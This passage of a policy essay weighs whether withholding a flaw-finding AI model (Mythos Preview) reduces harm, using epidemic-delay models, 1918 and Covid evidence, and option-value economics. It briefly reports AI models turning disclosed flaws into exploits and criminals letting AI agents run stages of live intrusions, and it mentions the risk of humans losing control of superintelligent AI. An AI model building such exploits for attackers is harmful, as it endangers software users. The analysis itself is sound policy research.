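Anthropic had a reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, because publishing them would help attackers. In the ledger, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw, which lets others check later that it has not altered the record. That addresses part of Schneier's complaint, but outsiders still cannot judge how important a flaw is until its details are public.

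Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from building a working attack on it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them on building attacks, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal based on an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both scored close to the maximum.

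Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws added to the public catalogue was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing's partners also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on searching, and earlier models might have found as much for the same money. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's review, published in June before Garrity's comparison of severity ratings, concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity.

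If Epoch AI is right, the delay mainly held back the ability to build attacks. That could still help, because attackers who find a flaw with an ordinary model may not be able to exploit it before maintainers repair it. Wide access would have given attackers a model that, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and in the core of Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Withholding the model protected people who were late to install an update, but only if they installed it before the delay ended.

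### Attacks since April

The most important repairs may not be visible outside the partner companies. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, but Anthropic has not said how many they fixed, and its dashboard covers only open-source projects. If the partners fixed half of those flaws, they would have made about eight times as many repairs as all the patches on the dashboard. VulnCheck's figure of 217 and Anthropic's figure of 629 would then both leave out most of the programme's effect.

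Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The release of GPT-5.5 that month shows little about this because GPT-5.5 was weaker at building attacks, though sceptics point out that its release caused no catastrophe.

Data on attacks so far are hard to interpret. VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45 percent, and concluded that the flaws were of little use to them. But the rate would also be low if maintainers had repaired the flaws before attackers could use them. Attackers use few flaws of any kind. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists around 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, about 0.2 percent, as known to have been exploited. By that standard, Anthropic's flaws are not clearly less dangerous than average, though two cases are very few and VulnCheck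 used its own list of exploited flaws, not CISA's.

Attackers have begun to use AI in the ways Glasswing's founders feared. In November Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant reported that criminals and other hostile groups were letting AI agents carry out whole stages of live break-ins. In at least one operation, AI agents turned a new patch into a working attack without human intervention.

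Google also found that a group it suspects of spying for China had been exploiting a flaw in VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, since at least early September. Broadcom, which makes vCenter, released a fix more than two months later. As a launch partner, Broadcom had access to Mythos Preview in April, but it either did not find the flaw or did not fix it in time. Help Net Security's summary gives no sign that the attackers used AI to find the flaw.

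## Whether slowing an epidemic prevents deaths or only spreads them out

Nobody can observe what 2026 would have been like without Project Glasswing, but public health officials have slowed many epidemics that they could not stop, and researchers have counted the deaths that followed. In March 2020, governments around the world closed schools and told people to stay at home to "flatten the curve", the graph of new Covid-19 cases over time. A flatter curve has a lower peak and takes longer to come down. Critics objected that if most people catch the virus in the end, slowing it only changes when they fall ill.

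### Why an epidemic infects more people than it needs to

Epidemiologists often start with the SIR model, a simplified version of work that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. It sorts a population into people who are susceptible to a disease, people who are infectious, and people who have recovered and cannot catch it again. Write S for the susceptible share of the population and I for the infectious share. Then

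dS/dt = −β·S·I

dI/dt = β·S·I − γ·I

where β sets how fast infectious people pass the disease on and γ sets how fast they recover. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R₀. It is the average number of people whom one infectious person infects when everybody else is still susceptible.

*Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics* gives an R₀ of 2 to 3 for the 1918 influenza. If R₀ is 2.5, then once 60 percent of people have caught the disease, only 40 percent of an infectious person's contacts can still catch it. Each case then leads to just one more (2.5 × 0.4 = 1), and infections begin to fall. That 60 percent is the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R₀.

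The epidemic doesn't stop there. In the model, 23 percent of the population is infectious on the day the threshold is crossed, and each of them still infects almost one other person. The share s of people who never catch the disease is the solution of

s = e^(−R₀(1 − s))

which is about 11 percent for an R₀ of 2.5. An unchecked epidemic therefore infects about 89 percent of people, although 60 percent would have been enough to make it shrink. The remaining 29 percent is the overshoot. Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model*, proved that the overshoot in this model can never exceed 29.8 percent of the population, and that it is largest when R₀ is about 2.15.

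They compared the model with the first wave of Covid-19 in Manaus, a Brazilian city where the virus spread with few restrictions. About 36 percent of residents had caught it by the peak and another 30 percent caught it afterwards. For an R₀ of 2.3, the model predicts 57 percent by the peak and another 29 percent afterwards, so only its second figure is close to what happened. People in Manaus probably changed their behaviour, or mixed less evenly than the model assumes.

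### Stopping close to the threshold

Overshoot is the reason that slowing an epidemic can lower the final count even if nobody ever invents a vaccine. Suppose a city with an R₀ of 2.5 imposes a complete lockdown, keeps it until nobody is infectious, and then returns to normal life. Later a traveller brings the virus back. The final number of infections depends on how many people had caught the disease when the lockdown began:

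| Infected when the lockdown begins | Infected in the end |
|---|---|
| No lockdown | 89% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 20% | 84% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% |

A lockdown that begins when 1 percent of the population has been infected leaves nearly everyone susceptible, so almost the whole epidemic happens after the lockdown lifts. Waiting until 60 percent have been infected ends the epidemic for good and spares a third of the people who would otherwise have caught the disease.

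Stricter temporary distancing can lead to more infections in total. If people cut their contacts by 39 percent from the start and keep this up until the virus is gone, 60 percent of them catch it, and there is no second wave when they stop. If they cut their contacts by half, only 37 percent catch it at first, but a second wave later brings the total to 76.5 percent. *Dynamic characterization of control SIR-type systems and optimal single-interval control* (2021) proves that temporary distancing, however well designed, cannot bring the total below the herd immunity threshold unless people gain immunity in some other way.

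*How Best Can Finite-Time Social Distancing Reduce Epidemic Final Size?* (Bliman and Duprez, 2020) calculates when best to start a short lockdown, using estimates for France in spring 2020 and an R₀ of 2.9. With no lockdown, 93 percent of the population would have caught Covid-19. A complete lockdown started at the best time would have lowered this to about 75 percent if it lasted 30 days, and to 66 percent, just above the herd immunity threshold, if it lasted 90. The best starting date was 21 May, ten days after France actually ended its lockdown, when almost 30 percent of the population, about twenty million people, would have been infected at once. Bliman and Duprez call this strategy unsustainable because it aims to stop the epidemic close to the threshold and does nothing to protect hospitals.

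The SIR model also assumes that everybody mixes with everybody else. In some models of social networks, people replace one contact with another. *Individual preventive measures during an epidemic may have negative population-level outcomes* (2018) describes cases in which this raises the final number of infections even though it lowers R₀. This is probably because the new contacts connect people whom the disease would otherwise never have reached.

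### Hospital beds and vaccines

Slowing an epidemic also saves lives if it keeps the number of patients below what hospitals can handle. Suppose 10,000 people in a city will need intensive care, hospitals can treat 1,000 a month, and 20 percent of treated patients die, compared with 80 percent of untreated ones. If they all fall ill over two months, 6,800 die. Over five months, 5,000 die, and over ten months, 2,000 die. Spreading the cases over twenty months saves nobody else, because ten months is already long enough for hospitals to treat every patient.

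The general rule is simple. If cases arrive at a steady rate r and do f(r) of harm a month, then N cases last for N/r months and do

N · f(r)/r

of harm in total. Slowing the arrivals lowers the total only if f(r)/r, the harm per case, rises with r. In the city it rises above 1,000 patients a month and is constant below that.

Finally, people who fall ill later may benefit from a vaccine or treatment that was not available earlier. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, thought this was the main benefit of slowing an influenza pandemic. "Anything else is just delay," he told CIDRAP News for *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007). A treatment can arrive within months. In June 2020, three months after the first European lockdowns, a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among Covid patients on ventilators by about a third.

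Slowing an epidemic postpones deaths without preventing them when hospitals either have enough beds anyway or cannot help, the measures end with most people still susceptible, and no vaccine or treatment arrives in time. A village that isolated itself for a month in 1918, with one resident in a hundred infected, and then reopened while the virus was still circulating nearby would have gained little beyond a month's delay.

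### American cities in 1918

The 1918 influenza comes close to being a test of the effect of overshoot alone, because a vaccine doctors developed at the time did not work and hospitals had few effective treatments. Cities closed schools and theatres, banned gatherings or isolated the sick, but few did so for more than six weeks. If the SIR model is roughly right for an R₀ of 2.5, such measures could have lowered the peak a great deal, but total deaths by a third at most.

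Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch (2007), in *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic*, compared 17 cities. In those that acted early, the worst week was about half as deadly as in the others. Total excess deaths were only about 20 percent lower, and the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker.

Markel, Lipman and colleagues (2007), in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*, used 24 weeks of records from 43 cities to measure how long each city waited to act after its weekly death rate from influenza and pneumonia reached twice the usual level. In the worst week, the median city among those that acted early had 68 deaths per 100,000 people, 46 percent fewer than the 126 in the median city among those that acted late. Over all 24 weeks, the median was 451 deaths per 100,000 for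 cities that acted early and 580 for those that acted late, a difference of 22 percent.

Bootsma and Ferguson (2007), in *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, fitted an epidemic model to weekly deaths in 16 cities. They estimated that the measures cut total deaths by perhaps 10 to 30 percent, and that many cities introduced them too late and lifted them too early. Measures in San Francisco, St. Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City reduced transmission by up to 30 to 50 percent, but deaths fell by a smaller percentage. As in the example of people who halve their contacts, many residents were still susceptible when the measures ended.

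The pattern of second waves supports this explanation. Markel and colleagues found no city with a second peak while its first set of measures was still in force. In Denver, deaths fell after the city acted, rose after it relaxed the measures, and fell again when it reimposed them. Denver's total of 631 deaths per 100,000 was well above the average of 500.

Barro (2020), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, doubted that such comparisons show cause and effect. A city may close its schools for longer because many people are dying, which makes the closures look less useful than they were. Barro therefore looked for differences in policy that deaths had not caused. The deadly autumn wave entered the country around Boston, and cities farther away had more time to prepare and imposed more measures. For each of 45 cities, he used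 distance from Boston and whether the city had a powerful mayor to predict how many days of measures it would impose, then compared deaths with these predictions.

More measures clearly flattened the curve. About 47 more days of measures, counting each type separately, lowered the ratio of deaths in the worst week to deaths in the average week by 1.1, from a mean of 4.6. Barro estimated that the same increase lowered total deaths by about 8 percent, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

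This result contradicts the epidemiologists less than it seems to. Barro's margin of error runs from a reduction in deaths of about 23 percent to an increase of about 6 percent, so it includes the 20 percent reduction that Hatchett and colleagues found. He also acknowledges that his method of predicting the measures is somewhat weak for total deaths. All four studies found that the measures lowered peak deaths much more than total deaths. They differ on whether the reduction in total deaths was modest or close to zero.

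Barro offers two explanations for the weak effect on deaths. Cities may have lifted the measures too soon, since school closures lasted 36 days on average, or the measures may mostly have delayed deaths. He sees evidence for the first explanation in Australia, which kept the virus out throughout 1918 with a strict maritime quarantine. Influenza arrived in 1919, but the later deaths did not make up for those avoided earlier. Over three years it killed 0.3 percent of Australians, compared with 0.7 percent of New Zealanders and an average of 1.4 percent across 48 countries. One possible reason is that the virus had become milder by then, in which case Australia benefited because the danger declined with time. A few small American communities may also have escaped influenza by closing themselves off (Markel, Stern and colleagues, 2006, *Nonpharmaceutical Influenza Mitigation Strategies, US Communities,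 1918–1920 Pandemic*).

Chapelle (2020), in *The medium-term impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, found support for the other explanation by counting deaths over a longer period. Among the 43 cities he compared, those with long-lasting measures had a smaller rise in death rates in 1918 but relatively higher death rates in the years that followed. Chapelle suggests that fewer of their residents had gained immunity that would have protected them against later strains of influenza. Markel and colleagues would have missed these later deaths because they stopped counting in February 1919. But death rates in growing cities can differ over several years for many reasons, and Chapelle warns against applying his result to Covid-19.

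The records of what cities did are imperfect too. In *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* (2007), the historian John Barry disputed parts of them and argued that New York announced a quarantine but probably never seriously enforced it. Barro repeated his analysis without the New York quarantine and got nearly the same results. Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease expert, added that what people did in 1918 may have been quite different from what officials recommended.

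### Covid-19 before and after vaccination

Delaying Covid-19 infections could also save lives by postponing them until a vaccine arrived, and the first trials of effective vaccines reported results within a year. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year of use. John Ioannidis and colleagues later estimated only 2.5 million for 2020 to 2024, partly because they assumed that infection was less deadly. In the lower estimate, about four-fifths of the prevented deaths were among people vaccinated before they first caught the virus. Countries that had kept infections low until vaccines arrived therefore had the most to gain from them.

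New Zealand and Australia show how much delaying an epidemic can reduce deaths. Both closed their borders in March 2020. By the end of 2021, New Zealand had recorded about 50 Covid deaths, and both countries had given two vaccine doses to roughly nine in ten adults. They then let the virus spread. In 2022, about 2,300 people died of it in New Zealand and about 10,000 in Australia, or roughly 450 and 380 per million people.

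Hong Kong had also kept the virus out, with just over 200 deaths by the end of 2021. It had offered vaccines for most of that year, but with almost no virus around, many older people saw little reason to get vaccinated. Most residents over 80 were still unvaccinated when the Omicron variant arrived. About 9,000 people died in the first five months of 2022, or 1,200 per million. Hospitals ran out of room and put patients on beds outdoors, so the city lost the benefit of patients arriving more slowly, as well as most of the benefit of vaccines.

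Mainland China ended its "zero Covid" policy in December 2022. Official figures covered only deaths in hospitals, so researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle used university obituaries and internet searches to estimate excess deaths. They estimated 1.87 million in two months, or about 1,300 per million people, with a range of 0.7 to 4.4 million deaths. About a third of people over 80 had received fewer than two vaccine doses, and only 40 percent had received three. Two doses of a Chinese vaccine protected older people less than two doses of a Western one, but data from Hong Kong showed that three doses of either type gave strong protection. China could therefore have prevented many of these deaths with vaccines it already had.

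China used its delay badly, but the delay still seems to have prevented more deaths than it postponed. If the original virus had infected 80 percent of 1.4 billion unvaccinated people and killed 0.5 percent of those infected, 5.6 million would have died, though the assumed death rate is rough. The comparison with New Zealand shows how much more China could have achieved in the same three years.

### Hospital patients and software flaws

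In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) describe managed access to restricted AI models as a kind of quarantine, and compare the software flaws that AI finds to Covid patients who arrived faster than hospitals could treat them. They worry less about a single catastrophic cyberattack than about developers facing more flaws than they can sort, test and fix.

The analogy works well for queues. Suppose maintainers can fix 100 flaws a month and 1,200 become known. If 100 become known at the start of each month, the average flaw waits two weeks. If all 1,200 become known at once, the average wait is six months, which gives attackers twelve times as long to use them. Glasswing's maintainers are in this position because they received reports several times faster than they released patches. Rushing the repairs is risky too. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted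 airports around the world.

Recovery from attacks also depends on how quickly they arrive, for the same reason. Suppose one team of specialists needs a week to restore a hospital's computers after an attack. If criminals attack twelve hospitals, one each week, every hospital is offline for a week. If they attack all twelve on the same day, the average hospital is offline for six and a half weeks, and the last one for twelve. A delay that spread the attacks out week by week would prevent most of this harm even if all twelve still happened.

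But people who have not caught a virus are healthy, whereas an unreported flaw is already in the software. Slowing the reports therefore protects users only while attackers can't find the flaws themselves, so a delay has to slow attackers' discoveries. If attackers already had a model as good as the defenders', they could find any of the 1,200 flaws from the first day, and slower reports would only make the maintainers' work less stressful.

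For much everyday crime, the rate hardly affects the total harm. If a gang steals $1,000 from each of 100 households, the loss is $100,000 whether the thefts take one month or ten. In the formula above, f(r)/r is constant, so spreading the thefts out doesn't reduce the total loss unless the police catch the gang in the meantime.

Cyberattacks also have no real equivalent of overshoot. In an epidemic, each infection leaves the virus one fewer person to infect, which eventually ends the epidemic. A company that loses its customers' data in March can lose it again in June, and the March attack doesn't protect its competitors. The closest exception is a computer worm, a program that copies itself between machines. Once owners have repaired most vulnerable machines, a worm runs out of new targets much as a virus does. Fraud and extortion don't spread this way, so stopping close to a threshold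 can't reduce them.

An epidemic in a city of a million people can infect at most a million before the survivors' immunity fades. Because of that limit, cases prevented in spring can return in autumn. Cybercrime has no such limit, so a theft prevented this year won't necessarily happen next year. But this also means the danger won't end on its own after some number of attacks.

The only part of the analogy left is the vaccine, a role Ee and Kraprayoon give to AI tools that write patches, sort reports and keep track of which programs an organisation runs. They warn that restrictions without such tools could end as China's zero-Covid policy did. They propose a programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US government's effort to develop and distribute Covid vaccines. It would choose which defenders need help first, turn AI models into tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to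 install them at hospitals, water companies and ports. The US agency ARPA-H is already spending over $40 million on tools to find and repair flaws in hospital systems.

These tools would need far more upkeep than a vaccine. A nurse can give a dose in minutes, and the patient then has some protection for months with no further effort. A patching tool protects a hospital only as long as staff run it, test its patches and install them. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that hospitals have to compete with banks for people who can do this work.

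## Waiting in order to learn before an irreversible release

A delay can lower total risk even if nobody builds a patching tool or a vaccine in the meantime, because the developer may learn during the wait that a release would be dangerous and decide against it. In the 1970s, economists worked out when this is a good reason to wait by studying decisions about wild land.

### The value of being able to decide later

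Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked whether to build on an unspoilt piece of land now or wait. Building is irreversible, while waiting keeps the option to build later, and people may learn only with time how much they value the land. Cost-benefit analysts often replaced this unknown future value with its average, which leads to building too readily. Claude Henry described the same "irreversibility effect" in another 1974 paper.

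Twenty years later, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, summarises their argument with a factory that costs $1,000 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year the price will be permanently either $150 or $50, with even odds. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now brings an average profit of $100. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises brings an average of about $295, even though the firm gives up a year of sales.

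The same calculation works for an AI model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model's weights brings a benefit of 4 in each of two periods but has a 0.2 probability of causing an irreversible loss of 30. Publishing now is worth 4 + 4 − 0.2 × 30, or +2. If the developer waits one period, learns whether the model is safe, and publishes only if it is, the expected value is 0.8 × 4, or +3.2. If it waits and learns nothing, publishing in the second period is worth 4 − 6, or −2, so its best option is never to publish, which is worth 0.

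| | Benefit of 4 per period | Benefit of 6 per period |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +2 | +6 |
| Wait, learn, publish only if safe | +3.2 | +4.8 |
| Wait without learning | 0 | 0 |

With a benefit of 6, the developer should publish at once, despite the same 20 percent chance of the same loss. If b is the benefit per period, p the probability of harm and L the loss, waiting to learn is better than publishing now when

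b < p·L / (1 + p)

which here means a benefit below 5.

Economists use "option value" for two different amounts in this example. Arrow and Fisher's version, also called quasi-option value, is what the information is worth to someone who is waiting anyway. Here it is 3.2, because learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 3.2. Dixit and Pindyck's version is what the developer gains from being allowed to postpone the decision, which is 1.2, the difference between 3.2 and 2. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that the two measure different things, although Fisher had presented them as formally equivalent. With a benefit of 6, the information is worth 4.8 to a developer who waits, but releasing immediately is still better.

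Waiting has this advantage only if the release is irreversible, information arrives during the wait, and the decision can still change. A developer that has promised to publish next year regardless of its test results gets −2, however much it learns. Fisher points out that the freedom to postpone and the information gained by waiting have value only together.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Few decisions about software are harder to reverse than publishing a model's weights. Pilz and colleagues contrast it with structured access, in which the developer runs the model on its own computers and can keep adjusting what users may do. The US order to disable Claude Fable 5 worked because Anthropic hosted the model. A similar order would have achieved little against the open-weight GLM-5.2, because other people already had copies.

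A developer that publishes a model also cannot take it back if people later learn to do new things with it. No test before release can cover a technique that nobody has invented yet, so some of the most important information may arrive too late for the developer to use.

Hosting the model lets the developer earn the benefits while learning whether the model is harmful. Suppose the developer hosts it from the start, discovers any harm by the end of the first period, and prevents half of the loss of 30 by withdrawing the model. Hosting is then worth 4 − 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 4, or +4.2, compared with +2 for publishing and +3.2 for waiting.

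But withdrawing a model does not undo everything it did. Criminals keep the exploits they built with it, and rivals keep any models they trained on its answers. If h is the part of the loss that remains after withdrawal, hosting is worth 7.2 − 0.2h. It therefore beats waiting only if h is below 20, which means withdrawal must prevent more than a third of the damage. That seems plausible for a model that finds software flaws, since each flaw takes new work to find and people keep repairing them. It is much less plausible for a model that has given someone usable instructions for making a pathogen.

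Some uses of hosted models are hard to reverse for social reasons. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which teachers may be unable to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

### Learning from tests and learning from use

How much a developer learns by waiting depends on where the information comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it comes simply with time. Each industry in their economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster happens, some of the industries that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become. Every year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none will come. If μ is the probability they give to a disaster and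 λ is the rate at which a disaster would show itself if there is going to be one, then

dμ/dt = −λ·μ·(1 − μ)

In the paper's illustration, μ starts at 20 percent, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries that have switched to the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best plan is therefore to adopt very slowly, with only about 3 percent of industries switched after 20 years and full adoption after about 40 years. If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6, full adoption should take almost 60 years. This is because a faster-improving technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and its long-run benefits are so large that a few years' delay hardly reduces them.

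This planner is cautious because adoption may prove irreversible and waiting allows more learning, not because of any particular dislike of risk. But the result depends on the assumption that people learn equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity and argue that people can often recognise misuses before a technology is widespread. They leave for future work the case in which early adoption speeds up learning.

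Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, compares Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which he calls "lab learning", with learning by doing, in which people can discover a harm only if they use the technology. In his model, the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Society therefore learns nothing by waiting, and if adoption is reversible, it makes sense to adopt quickly.

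This can be true even when the first period's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. Suppose the hosted model brings a benefit of 2 per period and, if harmful, does damage of 15 before the developer withdraws it. With a 20 percent chance of harm, the first period has an expected result of 2 − (0.2 × 15) = −1. The 80 percent chance that the model is safe and can stay in use adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in the second period. The total is +0.6, compared with 0 for a developer that withholds the model and learns nothing.

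If adoption cannot be reversed, partial adoption may be best. Suppose that in Gans's model AI brings a benefit of 4 per period and has a 30 percent chance of doing damage of 12 per period. Adopting it everywhere at once is worth 0.8, and waiting until the second period is worth 0.4. Adopting it in 58 percent of the economy, and in the rest only if no harm appears, is worth about 1.2. A developer can open a hosted model to users in stages like this, but it cannot limit published weights to part of the economy.

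Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses and misinformation, which depend on how millions of people respond. Laboratories can't reproduce that response, but they can measure whether a model can break into a network. AISI did this on simulated networks, and tested some models before outside users had access. Lab learning is therefore better suited to identifying dangerous capabilities, and learning by doing to finding out what happens once people have them. Project Glasswing fell between the two, since a limited group used the model on real software. It showed that the main obstacle was checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them, which no test of the model alone would have revealed.

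A developer can also let a rival release first and watch what happens. This takes little effort, but if every company waits, nobody learns anything from real-world use.

Tests can also miss a danger. Suppose they detect a dangerous model with probability c and never reject a safe one. In the original example, with weights and a benefit of 4, each dangerous model that slips through costs 26 (the loss of 30 minus one period's benefit), and there is a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous. Waiting is then worth

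3.2 − 5.2·(1 − c)

which is better than publishing now only if the tests catch at least 77 percent of dangerous models. Evaluators who don't get the best performance out of a model will tend to miss what it can do, so a wait with weak tests may be worse than no wait.

### When better information is a reason for caution

Many environmental treaties contain the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone affordable measures against serious and irreversible damage. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether expecting to know more later is a reason to be more careful now. They considered a product that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that builds up as people use it.

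The prospect of better information about a product's safety has two opposite effects on how much people use it today. They can use it freely because they will be able to cut back if scientists find that it is harmful ("learn then act"). But using it freely leaves them facing a larger risk later, which is a reason to cut back at once ("act then learn"). Gollier and colleagues prove that the second effect is stronger only if people's prudence (how strongly a riskier future makes them save) is more than twice their risk aversion (how much they dislike a gamble).

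For the utility function that economists use most often, risk aversion at consumption x is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Prudence exceeds twice risk aversion only if γ is below 1. Economists often assume values above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that existential risk will eventually fall requires them. With such values, people who expect scientists to settle the question soon should use more of the product now than if they expected no answer, though still less than if they knew it was harmless.

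Gollier and colleagues describe their conditions as quite restrictive but plausible, and find that the conditions stay basically the same when there is a limit on how much people can cut back later. Their result fits hosted access better than published weights. A company that allowed too much hacking assistance in March can impose stricter limits in April, but it can't make up for publishing a dangerous model's weights by publishing less of the next model.

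A company may publish even when society would be better off if it waited. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (Gollier and Treich, 2003) explains why competitive economies are unlikely to produce precautionary policies by themselves. One reason, from Acemoglu and Lensman, is that firms take only part of the damage into account. Suppose the developer in the example would bear only a third of the loss of 30. Publishing now is worth 8 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 to the company, and waiting is still worth 3.2, so it publishes.

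Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxes on early use, and also a rule that lets industries with little potential for harm adopt the technology freely but bans the most dangerous uses until a set date. They show that some version of this rule always improves on leaving the choice to firms, although regulators need a rough idea of which uses are most dangerous.

### Building the brakes

The option to wait is worth having before anyone knows whether it will be needed. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, made this case in 2026 in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He argues for "building the brakes", which means giving companies and governments the option to restrain AI development if they get stronger evidence that safety requires it. He is concerned with humans losing control of superintelligent AI rather than with criminals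 misusing it, but his argument is also about option value.

Carlsmith distinguishes red-lighting, which means stopping dangerous development, from green-lighting, which means approving it once it is safe enough. Some advocates of restraint want to stop everything and work out the rest later. He thinks they overlook the research the pause is meant to allow. He also thinks governments are less likely to adopt a plan with no way to restart. He prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability and that developers can meet.

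He is more optimistic about regulation within one country than between countries, though still fairly pessimistic. Aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise examine a company's safety case without passing its secrets to competitors. An international version is much harder to set up. If American and Chinese officials sat on the same panel, the United States would expect any method it submitted for approval to leak, and a leak would help the secret projects the agreement was meant to prevent.

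International limits on AI development would also weaken over time. Governments can find large data centres and restrict the supply of advanced chips, but they cannot easily check whether a rival's researchers are improving their algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that these improvements halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer stops, a rogue project with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might be slower during a pause because fewer people would be working on it, or faster if AI systems do the research. Carlsmith thinks restrictions on computing power could hold for at least a few years but doubts they could hold for decades.

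Whether countries would slow down depends on what they expect from each other. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you lower the risk by rushing too. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 percent to 50, which would seem worthwhile only to someone with a very strong desire for power. Each side does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate.

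This is more hopeful than an ordinary arms race, in which each side gains by building more weapons whatever the other does. But a country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too, which gives the rival the same reason. Carlsmith also notes that a government that doesn't believe in the danger will press ahead regardless.

### Waiting can be irreversible too

The argument for waiting compares a release that nobody can undo with a pause that anyone can end. Critics can reply that pauses also do permanent damage, and economists have long accepted this in principle. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, just as lost benefits can. Gollier and colleagues quote the economist Charles Kolstad, who pointed out that a society that invests in pollution control can't instantly get its money back if it then learns that the pollution does little harm.

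The most obvious permanent loss is the benefit people would have had during the wait. A patient who dies before a useful model is released gains nothing from it. The example already includes this loss, because the developer that waits gives up the first period's benefit of 4. Waiting is still better, but only by 1.2, so any further permanent loss larger than that would make publishing now the better choice.

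Waiting could also entrench gatekeepers, because a government or company that controls access to the best models gains influence that it may be reluctant to give up. Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that interested parties can exploit scientific uncertainty, for example to protect domestic industries from competition. Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power, especially if one country enforced it through military dominance. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. Expiry dates make the waiting easier to reverse.

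A lost lead may be harder to recover. Carlsmith thinks that if democratic countries slow down and authoritarian ones don't, the authoritarian countries could gain power that in the extreme case becomes permanent. He criticises others who worry about AI safety for being too reluctant to admit this trade-off. An agreement could in theory preserve everyone's relative position, but in practice the leader might lose some or all of its advantage.

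These objections are much stronger against restraining development across a whole country than against holding back one model's weights. A company that publishes the weights six months late loses six months of benefits and perhaps some customers, but it can still publish. If it publishes today and the model turns out to be dangerous, it has no comparable way to reverse the decision. When a delay could make a country lose its lead, both choices may be irreversible, and option value alone isn't enough to choose between them.

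### Options that lapse

An option is also worth less if nobody will be able or willing to use it. Suppose a regulator can approve a model after the wait but refuses safe models with probability s. Waiting is then worth 3.2 × (1 − s), which is less than the value of publishing now if s is above 37.5 percent. The regulator's willingness to approve safe models is therefore part of what makes waiting worthwhile, even for someone who cares mostly about preventing disasters. If officials are blamed for every accident but never for withholding a useful model, s could easily be high.

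Waiting can also fail because another developer publishes an equally dangerous model before the first developer can decide. If the probability of this is r, waiting is worth 3.2 − 5.2r, which is less than the value of publishing now when r is above 23 percent. Open-weight models are only about four to seven months behind on cyber abilities, so a developer that waited a year to learn whether a cyber capability was dangerous would probably find that somebody else had already published it.

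The same 23 percent applies if the company itself publishes a model that it has found to be dangerous. By the end of the wait, the company may have announced a release date, signed contracts with customers and told investors to expect the revenue. Requiring an outside evaluator's approval before publication would make it harder for the company to ignore evidence that the model is dangerous, but only if the evaluator is also able to approve a release.

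## When restrictions also hold back defenders

In the example of a developer deciding whether to wait, the benefit of a model and the damage it might do were separate amounts. In cybersecurity they are hard to separate, because one of the main benefits of a model that can attack software is that it can help protect against attacks. A developer that withholds such a model may therefore increase the danger it wants to reduce.

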